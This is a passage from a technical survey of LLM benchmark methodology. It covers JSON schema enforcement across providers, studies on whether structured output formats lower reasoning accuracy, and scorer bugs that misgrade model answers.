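Wikipedia passages carry about 93% of the weight in the study's combined leaderboard, so it reflects little of how models perform on the other two sources. GPT-5.4, which ranks first, produced valid JSON for 99.97% of the Wikipedia questions but got every value right in only 48.6% of them. Invalid replies account for some of the lost score on the meetings, but even in Gemini 2.5 Flash's valid replies, only about 28% of the values matched.

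Exact-match grading marks some correct answers wrong. One model gave a deadline as "First of December" where the stored answer was "December 1st", and another left the prefix "ISBN:" off a correct book number. The paper also reports a softer measure based on shared words, but it doesn't reliably separate such cases from mistakes. By its formula, "First of December" scores 0.40, while "25 to 35", a wrong answer for a target age of "15 to 35 years", scores 0.57. A better schema would avoid the problem by requiring a date in a fixed format for the deadline and two integers for the ages.

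Singh and colleagues had the providers enforce the schema for three models on the meeting questions. Value accuracy changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. The pass rate rose for the two Gemini models and fell for GPT-5.4.

### What the providers accept

Providers enforce a schema through constrained decoding, which blocks any token that would break the format. Their structured-output modes support only part of JSON Schema. OpenAI's documentation as of August 2026 and Anthropic's as of October 2026 differ on several keywords that the two example schemas use or might need:

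| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Listed values | Up to 1,000 per schema | Yes, but capitalisation may differ from the list |
| Array length | Minimum and maximum | Only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| `uniqueItems` | Not among the supported keywords | Not supported |
| Number ranges | Yes | No |
| Optional fields | No, but a field may allow null | Up to 24 |
| Ban on extra fields | Compulsory | Compulsory |

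OpenAI and Anthropic both support every feature that the one-object-per-house schema uses. Neither supports `uniqueItems`, so the array version has to drop it and permits 19,683 replies again at OpenAI. At Anthropic, it also has to drop its maximum length, so it permits an unlimited number of replies. An author could still check the missing rules after the reply arrives.

The schema can keep the 216 by making each attribute a single field whose permitted values are the six possible orders, written as strings such as "Arnold, Eric, Peter". With six houses and six attributes, however, this takes 6 × 720 = 4,320 strings, far above OpenAI's limit.

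OpenAI and Anthropic return an error when a schema uses an unsupported keyword. Gemini ignores such keywords without warning, according to dottxt's *Provider Comparison*, a table by a company that sells a competing tool. If so, an author could believe that `uniqueItems` was enforced when it wasn't. The table, last checked in February 2026, also lists `anyOf` as unsupported in Gemini, but Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announces support for it. A test request that tries to produce a forbidden reply is more reliable than either source.

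Ferguson and colleagues showed how much these limits can matter. They had six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic extract data from 35 PDF documents, first with the schema in the prompt and then with the providers' structured-output modes. The share of valid replies fell from 51% to 37%. All three providers rejected the 31-field schema for résumés, which had produced valid replies in 26 of 42 attempts when it was in the prompt. A 369-field schema for company filings produced no valid replies either way. But structured output helped in some cases, such as with GPT-5.2, which had often returned nothing and went from 6.2% to 51.0% of fields correct on research papers.

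*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compared six constrained-decoding systems on the same problem, using 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software. It measured separately whether a system accepts a schema and whether the output then obeys it. OpenAI's system accepted 89% of the schemas for simple function calls but only 9% of a set with 100 to 500 fields each. Its output was valid for every schema it accepted from either set. XGrammar, an open-source system, accepted 69% of the large schemas, but its output was valid for only 41% of the ones it accepted. These figures are from early 2025 and the two systems ran different models, so they can't be used to rank the systems today.

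Geng and colleagues used the official JSON Schema test suite to distinguish two kinds of fault. An *under-constrained* system allows replies that the schema forbids. For example, a system that ignored `uniqueItems` would allow Arnold in every house. XGrammar had this fault in 38 of the suite's 45 categories. An *over-constrained* system blocks replies that the schema permits. XGrammar did this in only five categories, but the fault is more dangerous in a benchmark because it is harder to detect. Checking the reply against the schema exposes a forbidden value, but if the system blocks the correct answer, the model will give a wrong one that the schema permits, and the scorer will record an ordinary mistake.

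## Does answering in JSON make models reason worse?

Answering in JSON often makes models reason worse, but the effect varies widely. Researchers have found that requiring a set format, rather than letting models answer freely, can raise accuracy by more than 10 percentage points or lower it by more than 50. A benchmark that requires JSON may therefore partly test how well each model handles JSON.

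### How constrained decoding works

Authors can ask for JSON in the prompt or enforce it with constrained decoding. At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks the next token from these. Constrained decoding first sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, then scales up the rest so that they add up to 1:

q(x) = p(x) · v(x) / Z

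Here p(x) is the model's own probability for token x, given the prompt and the text so far. The factor v(x) is 1 if the format permits x at this point and 0 if it doesn't, and Z is the total probability of the permitted tokens.

Suppose a model is about to fill in the name for house 1. It assigns a probability of 45% to Peter, 30% to Arnold, 10% to Eric, and 15% to the word "The", perhaps as the start of "The gardener". The schema permits only the three names, so Z is 0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.85. Peter rises to 0.45 / 0.85 = 53%, Arnold to 35% and Eric to 12%. Peter is still one and a half times as likely as Arnold.

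However, the software checks only the next token, which can change how likely the model is to give each answer. Say the model is filling in Eric's hobby. It starts with "photograph" 60% of the time and "gardening" 40% of the time, and five times in six it would continue "photograph" with "er". The schema permits "photography" but not "photographer". The software allows both beginnings, but after "photograph" it allows only "y", so the model answers "photography" 60% of the time. If the author instead let the model write freely and discarded every invalid reply, 10% of the original replies would be "photography" and 40% "gardening", so "photography" would make up only 20% of the valid ones. The distortion helps here because "photographer" was the right idea in the wrong form, but in another puzzle it could just as well favour a wrong answer.

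### Three possible causes

A format can lower accuracy in at least three ways. The request itself may change how the model works, for example by making its reasoning shorter. The blocking may push it towards answers it would not otherwise give. Or the format may leave no room to reason before the answer. Four runs on the same problems help to separate these causes:

| Run | What the model does | What to compare |
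|---|---|---|
| Free | Answers in ordinary text | The control |
| Asked | Gets a prompt that requests JSON | Free minus asked gives the effect of the request |
| Enforced | Gets the same prompt, with invalid tokens blocked | Asked minus enforced gives the effect of the blocking |
| Delayed | Reasons freely, then writes JSON | The recovery suggests how much the lack of room cost |

The first two differences add up to the total effect of the format in the enforced run. The third cause overlaps with them. A model that is only asked for JSON can still write its working first and put the JSON at the end. If the software enforces JSON from the first token, the model can't write its working first, and the resulting loss is measured as an effect of the blocking.

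### How the dispute began

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on three reasoning tasks. To get formatted answers, they used a provider's JSON mode, instructions in the prompt, and a two-step method in which the model answers in ordinary language and then converts its answer to the required format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in plain text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON without a schema, and 49.3% when the prompt gave a JSON schema.

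Some of the losses had little to do with reasoning. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on the same problems, but about 60% of its JSON replies caused parsing errors. Parsing errors can't explain every loss, though. In a task where the model joins the last letters of several words, Llama 3 8B fell from 70.1% to 28.0%, with parsing errors in only 0.15% of its replies.

GPT-3.5 Turbo did even worse on the last-letter task in JSON mode, scoring 1.8% against 56.7% in plain text. Tam and colleagues found that every JSON-mode reply gave the answer before the reasoning. JSON mode at the time guaranteed valid JSON but not the order of the fields. They later tested GPT-4o-mini with OpenAI's newer service, which enforces a full schema. With the schema, it scored 86.1% on the last-letter task (83.1% in plain text) and 91.7% on GSM8K (94.6% in plain text).

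Will Kurt's *Say What You Mean*, published in November 2024 on the blog of the company .txt (also written dottxt), disputed the paper's conclusions. *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes his objection as being that the constrained and unconstrained settings were compared unfairly. The field-order problem partly supports this objection. GPT-3.5 Turbo had room to reason in only one condition, so the comparison can't show the effect of JSON syntax alone.

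### What the request costs

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), the largest of the 2026 studies, separates the effect of asking for a format from the effect of constrained decoding, which blocks tokens that would break the format. Ten models were given competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and a multiple-choice version of ZebraLogic. The study compares their free answers with answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, with and without constrained decoding. For the six models with downloadable weights, this makes 144 comparisons with the free answers (6 models × 3 tasks × 4 formats × 2 decoding settings).

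The difference was statistically significant in 76 of the 144 comparisons, and 72 of those were losses. If the format made no difference, about seven comparisons would be significant at the 5% level by chance. Mathematics had 40 significant losses in 48 comparisons, and ZebraLogic had 26. Only seven comparisons were significant on the science questions, so the evidence of harm there is much weaker.

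Asking for the format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Enforcement raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but the scoring already accepted right answers in invalid replies, so better formatting alone couldn't raise accuracy. For the mathematics answers, Lee and colleagues replaced their pattern-matching scorer with a language model because the scorer kept missing correct answers inside the markup. That cut the average loss from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss came from scoring errors.

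The blocking lowered scores by 1.6 points on average, but some losses were much larger. On mathematics in JSON, SmolLM3-3B lost 11.9 points when asked for the format and a further 10.9 when the blocking was added. The closed model GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points on mathematics when asked for XML, but 59.4 when the software enforced it. Its replies became much shorter, and it sometimes wrote in the answer field that it would proceed to solve the problem. Enforced JSON did not harm its performance, which suggests that its training had prepared it for JSON but not for the other formats.

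The newer closed models lost little or nothing when asked for a structured format. Averaged over all the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano gained 2.5 each. On ZebraLogic, asking for JSON raised GPT-5.4 nano's score by 13.5 points. Lee and colleagues read a sample of the puzzles it solved only in a structured format and found mostly genuine reasoning errors in the free-form replies. The template's separate field for reasoning may have led the model to reason more carefully. All ten models date from 2024 or 2025, and the open ones have at most 32 billion parameters, so these averages may not hold for current models.

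Reply length may help explain why merely requesting a structured format does harm. The structured reply was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of the pairs, and the typical difference was 162 tokens. The models changed from a right answer to a wrong one most often when the format made the reply much shorter or much longer. Overall, about a quarter of the right free-form answers became wrong in a structured format. Much of this is probably chance, because each model answered each question once, with random sampling, and many wrong answers also became right.

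### Long schemas and short limits

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found a much larger loss for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models that showed no loss in *The Format Tax*. The test used 100 mathematics problems of the hardest level. One prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning. Another asked for a long JSON reply with fields for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the answer. A third asked for the same content in ordinary prose, which helps separate the effect of JSON from that of a long list of instructions.

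| Model | Short prompt, free answer | Long prompt, prose | Long prompt, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku does as well as Sonnet in free text, and the 2,048-token limit on replies explains most of its loss in JSON. Haiku hit that limit in 49% of its JSON replies, and 45 of those 49 replies were wrong. Fan instead argues that writing valid JSON and solving the problem compete for a model's limited capacity, and that Sonnet has enough for both but the weaker models don't.

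The further tests make it possible to see why the two studies disagree:

| Claude Haiku 4.5 on mathematics | Free | JSON | Format cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan: hardest problems, long schema, 2,048 tokens | 88.7% | 52.5% | 36.2 |
| Fan: the same with 4,096 tokens | 88.7% | 81.7% | 7.0 |
| Fan: the same with 8,192 tokens | 88.7% | 84.0% | 4.7 |
| Fan: hardest problems, one reasoning field and an answer | 86.0% | 90.3% | −4.3 |
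| Fan: school-level problems, long schema | 96.0% | 96.0% | 0.0 |
| Lee and colleagues: mixed problems, short schema, 8,192 tokens | 91.8% | 92.9% | −1.1 |

Either a higher token limit or a shorter schema removes most of the loss. The loss is also smaller on easy problems, probably because they leave enough room for both the working and the extra fields. Haiku did very badly only when hard problems, a long schema and a low limit were combined. A low limit can also sharply lower accuracy on free answers. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens and 93.2% with 1,024.

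GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for Fan's explanation. None of its JSON replies hit the token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 tokens brought its score only to 36%. With the short schema, it scored 58.3%, compared with 59.0% in free text. Something about the long schema clearly hurt its score, but Fan varied the length, the number of fields and the nesting together, so we can't tell from this test which one mattered.

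The results for Sonnet are less reliable than they look. When Fan repeated the long-schema test later, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions hardly changed. Fan suspects a change in the provider's service and keeps the original result. Even if the service did change, only the long-schema scores changed much, so the schema was lowering Sonnet's scores at the time of the second test.

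The way the model submits its answer had an even larger effect. In *function calling*, a model replies with arguments for a software function, such as one that receives the final answer. GPT-4o-mini solved 60% of the hard problems in free text, but only 10% when the interface forced it to call a function. When forced, it typically wrote 328 tokens instead of 752, all inside the call, with no working beforehand. When it could choose whether to call the function, it did so for only 8 of the 100 problems and scored 57%.

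GPT-4o, the larger model, also loses accuracy when the schema asks only for the answer. Its accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, and adding one field for reasoning raised it to 58.7%. Haiku scored 89.7% with the answer-only schema, presumably because it wrote its working before the JSON. The schema was only in the prompt, so nothing prevented this.

For the strongest models, the evidence that JSON hurts reasoning is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems when answering in free form and 91.0% when answering in JSON. With JSON, it missed ten problems it had solved in free form and solved three it had missed. If each of these 13 changes were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, a split at least this uneven would occur about 9% of the time, so the drop could be chance.

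Fan reports that Yuan and colleagues (2026) used causal inference and found that output format had no causal effect in 43 of 48 scenarios, which suggests much weaker effects overall. Fan's own results on school-level problems are also close to zero. Large losses are still possible in particular cases, since the other five scenarios did show an effect. The share of scenarios with an effect depends heavily on which models and tasks the researchers choose, so a benchmark author can't use it to predict how much a particular schema will reduce performance on a particular set of hard problems.

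### Can blocking tokens do any harm?

Nguyen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, it can't. Take a fixed prompt and a fixed piece of reasoning that the model has already written. Let Y be the right answer, made up of T tokens, and let P(Y) be the probability that the model writes it without constraints. Constrained decoding divides the probability of each token by the Z for that step, so the probability of the whole answer becomes

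Q(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T).

Each Z is a sum of probabilities, so it cannot be greater than 1. Dividing by their product therefore never lowers the probability of Y. In the example with the three names, the probability of the right answer rose from 45% to 53%. The conclusion also holds for a model that always writes its most probable token. If every token of the right answer was already the most probable one, it still is after the software removes some of the others.

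The argument is correct if the format allows the right answer in the form the model would give it. Many models put JSON inside a code fence, a pair of markers that separate code from ordinary text. Suppose a model gives the right answer inside a fence 70% of the time, the right answer without a fence 10% of the time, and a wrong answer without a fence 20% of the time. A schema that forbids the fence leaves only the last two cases, so the model's accuracy falls from 80% to 10 in 30, or 33%.

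Whether the constraint helped depends on the scorer. A strict scorer that rejects fences would have given the free replies 10%, so the constraint appears to add 23 points, but a lenient one would have given them 80%, so the constraint appears to subtract 47. Nguyen and colleagues discuss this exception and count fenced replies as failures, since their prompt didn't ask for a fence. This strictness accounts for some of their most striking gains. Gemma 2 9B went from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K when the software enforced JSON, but only 0.2% of its replies without enforcement had passed the parser.

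They also tested models that reason freely and write only the final answer in JSON, which is closer to the setup in the proof. On the last-letter task, enforcing the format raised accuracy by at most 1.2 points for nine of the ten models. Also requiring exactly four letters had a larger effect, adding 17.4 points for Llama 3 8B. A model that had found the letters o, y, a and a but then wrote "oya" now had to write a fourth letter. Such a rule, like the ban on repeated names in the three-house schema, corrects mistakes that a reasoning test should count.

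The other condition is that the reasoning stays the same. If the constraint also covers the reasoning, Nguyen and colleagues say it can help or hurt. In their experiments, with the format enforced in both cases, Llama 3 8B scored 2.0% on the last-letter task when it reasoned inside a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned before the JSON. For Qwen3.5-27B, the scores were 93.3% and 95.7%.

This is the background to the 25.3-point loss that Verma measured for Llama-3.1-8B. The test used 200 GSM8K problems and five runs for each condition:

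| Model | Free | Asked for JSON | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Verma concludes that the decoder lowers accuracy and the request for JSON does not, the opposite of what Lee and colleagues found. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and found that blocking lowers its accuracy only slightly, by 1.2 points in Verma's study and about 2 on average in *The Format Tax*. They disagree about the request, which helped Qwen3-8B on Verma's school-level problems but hurt it on the harder tasks in *The Format Tax*. The evidence for blaming the decoder therefore comes mainly from the Llama results.

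Llama's loss is compatible with the proof if one of the conditions failed. When only asked for JSON, Llama may have written its working first, and enforcement would have prevented that. The schema may also have had no field for reasoning, or the software may have blocked replies that it should have allowed. Verma's chapter doesn't print the schema, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. The scores do show that the proof doesn't guarantee enforcement is harmless in practice.

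*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports a result that is harder to explain. Qwen2.5-1.5B was given 200 meeting requests to turn into calendar entries. It got 91.5% right when it was prompted for JSON and 48.0% when the software enforced the schema. Every reply was valid in both conditions. Of the 104 wrong entries in the enforced run, 102 were wrong only in the duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

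According to the formula, this should hardly ever happen. Every reply generated without enforcement already fit the schema, so blocking invalid tokens should have removed very little probability and changed very few replies. Either the software also restricted something else, such as spacing or field order, or the two runs differed in some other way.

Ray also tested three very small models on simple synthetic problems, with a schema that had room only for the answer. Enforcing the schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. On two-step arithmetic, accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3%. One model, SmolLM2, improved overall because its JSON had been so poor without enforcement. Its accuracy also changed when Ray used different decoding software.

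### How a format can reverse a ranking

Suppose that model A solves 80 of 100 puzzles in free text and model B solves 74. In JSON, A solves 15 fewer and B solves 2 fewer, so B now ranks first, 72 to 65, although neither model has changed. The order flips whenever A's score drops more than B's by a margin larger than A's lead in free text. Here the margin is 13 points and the lead is 6.

This happens with real models too. In Verma's test, Llama-3.1-8B leads gpt-oss-20b by 10 points in free text and by 1 point when the prompt asks for JSON. With JSON enforced, it trails by 20, although Verma warns that the enforced score for gpt-oss-20b is noisy. On Fan's hard problems, GPT-4o-mini beats GPT-4o 62.3% to 56.2% in free text but loses 34.3% to 44.0% with the long JSON schema. With only 100 problems, the 6-point lead in free text could partly be luck, but the JSON schema clearly lowers the smaller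 model's score more.

Readers can't tell from a single JSON score whether models differ in reasoning or in formatting. The score in the required format may be the right one for choosing a model to fill in calendar entries, but the score from free-form answers is usually closer to what an author making a claim about reasoning wants to know.

### Reason first, then format

The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before it has to follow the format. Many current models already do this in their hidden reasoning. When Lee and colleagues turned hidden reasoning on, accuracy in the required formats rose significantly in 43 of 72 comparisons and fell in 11. The falls were mostly on ZebraLogic, so even this remedy is worth testing on the benchmark in question.

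For other models, the author can put both stages into one reply. In *Thinking Before Constraining*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let a model reason freely until it produces a trigger token, and only then enforce the format. The later tests of this method in *Constrained Decoding* used the token that normally ends the reply as the trigger. The method added fewer than 15 tokens per reply.

A second call to the model also works, at roughly twice the cost. The first call solves the problem in ordinary text, and the second converts the answer to JSON. In *The Format Tax*, this improved scores in 42 of 72 comparisons and significantly worsened them in only two. The second call should only copy the answer, but when the models also used hidden reasoning, their ZebraLogic scores after the second call were 9 to 14 points higher than in the free control. Probably some first replies had run out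 of tokens and the second call finished the puzzle. A benchmark author can avoid this by giving the second call only the first reply, without the clues, and telling the model to leave the answer blank if the reply contains none.

If the reasoning has to go inside the JSON, the schema should be short, with a single reasoning field before the answer. The token limit should be high enough that almost no reply reaches it.

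Whatever the method, the author should run a free-form control on the same instances, with the same token limit and an equally lenient way of finding the answer. The results should include both scores, the number of problems solved only in free form, the number solved only in the set format, and the share of replies that hit the token limit. A large benchmark can run the control on a random sample, as long as the sample is big enough to detect a drop in score that would affect the ranking.

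The free-form control needs checking too. In Verma's first free-form run, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2% on problems where it normally scores about 92%, because hidden reasoning was on and used up the token limit before the answer. In Lee and colleagues' study, 16% of one model's free-form replies to ZebraLogic puzzles were guesses with no reasoning, which made the structured formats look better than they were. Reading a few dozen replies from each condition would reveal either problem.

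## How does a model's reply become a right or wrong mark?

A scorer finds the answer in the reply, parses it into values such as numbers or names, normalises those values to remove trivial differences, and compares them with the reference answer. Each step may take only a few lines of code, but a mistake in one can change a model's score by more than 80 percentage points.

### A complete scoring rule

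Koussios and colleagues publish the whole rule for PetriBench. The prompt asks for some reasoning and then a line that begins "Final Answer:", followed by a whole number or by True or False. For a question with a numerical answer, the scorer does the following:

1. It looks for "Final Answer:", in capitals or not, followed by a whole number.
2. If it finds none, it takes the last whole number that stands alone anywhere in the reply.
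3. It converts the text to a number and does no other tidying.
4. It gives credit only if the number equals the stored one. If the first two steps find nothing, the reply is a parse failure and counts as wrong.

The second step is the only fallback. It lets the scorer grade replies that omit the marker, but it can also pick the wrong number. The small Petri net from earlier can reach three markings: (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, 4). If a model lists them in that order and ends with "Final Answer: three", its answer is right, but the scorer finds no digit after the marker and takes the 4 from the last marking. A reply cut off at the length limit just after mentioning "3 firings" would be marked right by luck.

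Parse failures can push a score below chance. DeepSeek V4 Flash had far more failed replies than any other model, and most of them were unparseable. It scored 34.0% on the hard questions about whether a transition can ever fire, where guessing would score 50%. If its readable replies were no better than guesses, about 32% of its replies had no readable answer, since 0.5 × (1 − 0.32) = 0.34.

Finding the answer is harder when a reply contains several candidates. RuleArena's tax scorer takes the first amount described as owed or overpaid. Xiao and Cai found a reply that first gives the tax owed as $0, because payments cover it, and then correctly concludes that the filer has overpaid by $16,387. The scorer takes $0 as the answer.

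The scorer may also look for the answer somewhere other than where the prompt asks for it. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One prompt asks for a severity code on the last line, but the scorer takes the last such code anywhere in the reply. These two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the replies in which at least one of them found a code.

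Sometimes a scorer grades text that contains no answer. Another benchmark in the audit limited replies to five tokens, but the service that ran GPT-5.4 required a limit of at least 16, so every request failed. The scorer searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

### A deleted decimal point

LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks, has 96 test cases that ask how much tax someone owes. The scorer deletes all commas and decimal points from the reply and reads the first run of digits as a whole number p. It compares p with the reference answer r and gives credit if

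|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1,

which means that p must be within about 10% of r. The added 0.1 presumably prevents division by zero. In one case the reference is $259,487, and Xiao and Cai show what happens to three possible replies:

| Reply | p | p / (r + 0.1) | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| $259,487 | 259,487 | 1.00 | right |
| $259,487.13 | 25,948,713 | 100.00 | wrong |
| $2,594.87 | 259,487 | 1.00 | right |

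A model that includes the cents therefore loses the mark, while an answer 100 times too small gets it.

The formula has a separate fault when the reference is 0. The condition becomes |10p − 1| < 0.1, so p must lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and no whole number passes, including the correct answer, 0. Four of the 96 cases have a reference of 0, so a program that copied out the stored answers would score only 92.

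Xiao and Cai corrected the two faults one after the other and rescored the same replies. The table gives the number of accepted answers out of 96:

| Model | Original scorer | Decimal point kept | Zero also fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 | 87 | 91 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 9 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 84 | 88 |

All three models gained more than 80 percentage points, and GPT-6 Luna went from first to last. Fixing the decimal point before the formula would expose another fault, because the scorer would then reject "$0" for a reference of 0 and accept "$0.10". The corrected scores may still be too high because the scorer keeps the 10% margin, which would allow an error of nearly $26,000 in the case above.

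### Right answers in a different form

Normalisation can remove only the differences its author thought of. *PUZZLING-BENCH* (Sharma, Li and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 23,777 puzzles from an online puzzle forum, normalises answers more thoroughly than most benchmarks. Its scorer ignores capitals and punctuation, removes openings such as "the answer is", turns "forty-two" into 42, and treats 1/2 and 0.5 as equal. If the answer still doesn't match, a language model decides whether it means the same as the reference.

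On a set of 255 puzzles, exact match alone accepted only 45–60% of the answers that exact match and the judge accepted together, depending on the model. The nine models scored between 16.9% and 42.8% by exact match alone, and between 28.3% and 74.8% with the judge added. For a riddle with the reference answer "letter E", exact match accepted "The letter E", but only the judge accepted a plain "E". Riddle answers can be worded in more ways than a house number can, so exact match should reject far fewer correct answers on a benchmark with a fixed list of permitted values.

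Formulas are another common source of grading errors. A physics problem in PHYBench asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), and the stored answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the first expression by √6 gives the second, so they are equal. PHYBench's scorer measures how many edits would turn one expression into the other, and it gave GPT-5.6 Sol's answer a score of zero.

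The example comes from Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, who had physicists review six physics benchmarks. The reviewers sorted the apparent failures into three kinds:

- In a *model error*, the question and the stored answer are sound and the model is wrong.
- In a *grader error*, the question and the stored answer are sound and the model is right, but the scorer rejects its answer.
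- In a *benchmark error*, the question or the stored answer is faulty, whatever the model replied.

On four of the benchmarks, the reviewers examined 250 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. They found 143 benchmark errors, 95 grader errors and only 12 model errors. Almost all the grader errors were on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, which use rule-based scorers. Where two reviewers read the same question, they disagreed on the label in 56 of 196 cases, but 34 of those disagreements were about whether the question or the grader was at fault.

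Ansari and colleagues then removed or repaired the faulty questions and retested the models, with a language model as the grader. The corrected scores are much higher, but they cover fewer questions. The last column of this table gives the highest score GPT-5.6 Sol could have reached if removing questions had been the only change. It is calculated as if all the model's original credit came from the questions that were kept.

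| Benchmark | Questions | Original score | Corrected score | Most that dropping questions could give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 30.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 17.6% |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 100% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 82.3% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 62.2% |
| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 41.9% |

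Dropping questions explains very little of the gain on PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, so most of it must come from better grading. On HLE-Physics, dropping questions could explain the whole gain, because the reviewers removed 86 questions, all of which the model had failed.

Experts repaired 29 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark and kept the same grader, so the gain in score comes mainly from the repairs. CritPt's original score comes from another organisation, Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on 56 of CritPt's challenges before the experts changed any wording. The official answers aren't public, so the experts worked out their own, and the difference between the two scores could come from the grading, the answers or how each group ran the model.

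### Credit for wrong answers

Some scorers check only part of what the question asks for. In one task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of simulated office work, an AI agent has to tell three managers what their equipment requests cost and whether each department's $10,000 budget is enough. The scorer checks only the three totals. Xiao and Cai wrote replies with the right totals but all three budget judgments reversed, so a manager whose requests cost $11,917 would be told the budget was enough. These replies got full marks. When Xiao and Cai corrected the judgments but changed the $11,917 total by one dollar, the score fell to 0.25.

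Another task in the same benchmark requires a file with correct passwords for five users. The scorer counts correct rows without checking which users they belong to, so a file that repeats one user's correct row five times passes.

In WorkArena++, another office benchmark, a scheduling task allows at most an hour between requests. The checker applies that limit only when a setting equals "tight". Here the setting is "tight priority", so the checker uses its other limit, 24 hours, and accepts a two-hour gap.

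Xiao and Cai wrote the test replies and schedules themselves, so these cases show that the scorers can give false credit, but not how often agents receive it. These faults are also harder to notice than rejected answers, because a developer whose model scores 8 out of 96 on tax questions will probably look for a bug, while few people investigate a passing result.

### Replies that drop out of the total

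The score also depends on whether missing or unreadable replies count as wrong. If a model answers c of n questions correctly and f replies are missing or unreadable, its score is c/n if those replies count as wrong and c/(n − f) if they are excluded. Excluding them gives a model a higher score when it fails to answer questions it would have gotten wrong.

ConditionalQA's official scorer uses the second version. In Xiao and Cai's test, some replies were missing because they didn't fit the required JSON format. Counting these as wrong changes the comparison:

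| Model | Missing replies, out of 285 | Official score | Score with missing replies as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 52.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 58.0% | 47.2% |

Gemma seemed to be level with Haiku but was really 11 points behind.

Berriche and colleagues found an extreme case in which the scorer could read only two of Gemma 4's replies to 1,000 questions about the causes of software vulnerabilities. Both were right, and the scorer counted only those two, so it reported a score of 100%. Dividing by all the questions gives 0.2%, which is also a poor measure of the model's knowledge because it counts the 998 unread replies as wrong. Gemma 4 scored 70.9% with prompts, settings and answer extraction that worked for it.

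Time limits have a similar effect. Sharma and colleagues stopped any call after ten minutes and left failed calls out of the total. Models tend to run out of time on the puzzles they find hardest, so leaving those calls out raises the scores of slow models. When they reran some of the failed calls, Kimi K3's score dropped from 65.0% to 62.9% and Grok 4.7's from 55.0% to 50.6%.

The published ranking still leaves out failed calls. Kimi K3 has a score of 60.7% with 26 failed calls, and GPT-5.6 Sol has 60.0% with none. If failed calls counted as wrong, Kimi K3 would have 139 right answers out of 255, or 54.5%. Claude Opus 4.8, with 23 failed calls, would fall from 62.9% to 57.3%, and GPT-5.6 Sol would move from fifth place to third. But some of the failures were interface errors, so counting them all as wrong may be too harsh.

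### Comparing the remedies

For formulas, the natural remedy is *symbolic equivalence*. A computer algebra program such as SymPy subtracts one expression from the other and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. This would accept both forms of the rope tension and gives the same verdict every time. However, the program has to parse the reply first, and its settings greatly affect which answers it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes a test of four configurations of common mathematics checkers on rewrites mathematically identical to the stored answer. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures on answers it was supposed to handle. One checker also accepted answers that were off by one whenever the stored number was 10,000 or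 more.

A second language model, used as a judge, can recognise equivalent wording that no rule covers. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while model judges tend to err by accepting wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A model judge rejected 16.2% of the right answers and accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones. Some judges have accepted a reply consisting of a single colon.

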